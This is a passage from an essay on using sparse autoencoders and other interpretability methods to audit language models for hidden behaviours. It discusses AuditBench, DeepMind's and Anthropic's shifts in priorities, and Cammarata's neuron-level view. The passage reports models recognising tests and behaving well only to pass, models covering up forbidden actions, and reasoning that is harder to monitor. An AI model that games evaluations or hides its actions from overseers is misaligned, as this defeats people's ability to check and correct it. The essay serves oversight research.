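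| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | none |

The SAE with the most accurate reconstructions had no safety features. An auditor who chose it for its accuracy and searched for "violence" would find nothing, although the other SAEs show that the model represents violence. With 2,000 features active for an activation vector of 2,048 numbers, there is almost no pressure on any feature to represent one thing. The 200-feature version had the most safety features but the lowest average score.

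*AuditBench* has a related problem because its SAE was trained on the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, before anyone had planted a behaviour. The SAE could have features for regulation or programming contests, but it couldn't learn features for anything new in the altered models. An auditor can partly test for missing features by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. If the behaviour disappears while the model's other abilities remain, the behaviour probably depends on something the SAE left out.

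If the behaviour survives, the features between them carry what it needs, but possibly no single feature carries much of it. Suppose that the 25-point effect of the reassurance feature were spread evenly over 100 features. Ablating one of them would lower the rate of praise by 0.25 points. For a rate near one half, the number of answers needed both with and without the ablation to detect a change of size d (at two standard errors) is roughly

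n = 2 / d²

Detecting a 25-point change takes 32 answers with ablation and 32 without, while detecting a 0.25-point change takes 320,000 of each. If 100 features each contribute 0.25 points, no practical test would pick out any one of them, and all 100 labels might be harmless. Ablating the features together would reveal the effect, but only if the auditor already had a reason to group them.

Researchers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by taking the average difference in activation between two sets of prompts instead of using an SAE. This gives a single direction, even if an SAE would spread it over many features. Researchers can then skip labeling the SAE's features, but they need to know what they are looking for.

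### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs do badly when people act on a concept they have already specified, and well when people want to discover which concepts matter. They use this distinction to explain why some studies find SAEs useful and others don't. If they are right, how useful an SAE is to an auditor depends partly on whether the auditor already knows what to look for.

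The disappointing results fit this account. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to detect 113 known properties of text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers using SAE features were no better than those using the model's raw activations. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original. Wu and colleagues found that asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with an SAE feature.

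Peng and colleagues describe a procedure for discovery that takes modest human effort. For example, to find out what makes readers click on headlines, researchers train an SAE on the headlines' embeddings and select the features that best predict clicks. Only those features need explanations. The researchers then label the headlines directly for the concept in each explanation and check whether the concept still predicts clicks. This last step doesn't use the features, so it can correct for a feature that misses half of the headlines that fit its explanation.

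This approach deals persuasively with the lack of human time, by selecting before explaining, and with unreliable features, by labelling the data directly. It doesn't help with features that people have no words for, because Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean a concept that the researcher couldn't have named in advance but may recognise at once.

SAEs hardly helped the agent in *AuditBench*, even though it didn't know what the hidden behaviour was, which should favour SAEs. The reason may be how the features were ranked. In a study of headlines, researchers can use clicks to select features, but the *AuditBench* tool had nothing comparable and took the most active features, much like the ranking that put Python syntax first. An auditor with a copy of the model from before the suspect training could rank features by how much they had changed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by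 Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an agent compared activations before and after narrow training. It inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, though, so the advantage may be smaller for behaviour that emerges in other ways.

### Practical tests or a full account

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes judging methods by "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks where success would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe.

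Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured their progress mainly by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. They now think this was a mistake, because nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. They learned more from testing a practical prediction, that a classifier built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, which turned out to be mostly wrong. They also got poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from a model, but they still consider SAEs useful for discovering the unexpected.

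These complaints are about features and how researchers measured progress, and they would stand even if people had unlimited time to read. The same is true of the criticisms collected in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, which mentions that different teams' maps of the same model disagreed and that a feature for God might also be active on vaguely awe-inspiring text.

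Nanda and colleagues use Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the new approach. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model often recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They needed only one direction for a concept they had already identified, rather than a dictionary of features.

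Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes models at other levels of detail.

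Most of Lindsey's reasons concern what models now do. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so somebody has to work out what they were "thinking" at the time. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text, as natural language autoencoders do, is proving tractable. Limited human capacity is an indirect reason, because nobody could read feature pages fast enough to catch misbehaviour as it happens.

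Other researchers still want the full account. Cammarata objects to SAEs because they are a second model that only approximates the network, and he would rather study the neurons themselves. He reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old vision model, were easy to interpret, but that 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. If that holds more widely, some of the difficulty came from how researchers used to build networks, and better SAEs or more patient readers would not have solved it.

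In passages that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece in place limits where the others can go, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that people care about most. He thinks "deception" is a useful starting point, but that the parts of a network that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have important finer structure that nobody will find without looking. On this view, a search by label fails because people chose the categories before they had seen the parts. AI agents would run most of the experiments, so the limit on human reading time would matter less.

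A truly complete account would deal with harmless labels and missing features, but combinations would remain a problem. Nanda worries that completeness will be hard to guarantee, according to Hindustan Times. IBTimes UK reports that he also called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata says the idea that studying neurons might be most of what people need is highly speculative.

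The most popular reply to the DeepMind post defends ambitious research by arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. This is a fair point about how to divide up research over decades, but it is little help to an auditor who has to decide this month whether to trust a model. Researchers can compare the competing approaches for that purpose on the same test. None of the 13 set-ups in *AuditBench* gave the agent explanations of individual neurons, so adding a set-up that does would be an easy way to learn something.
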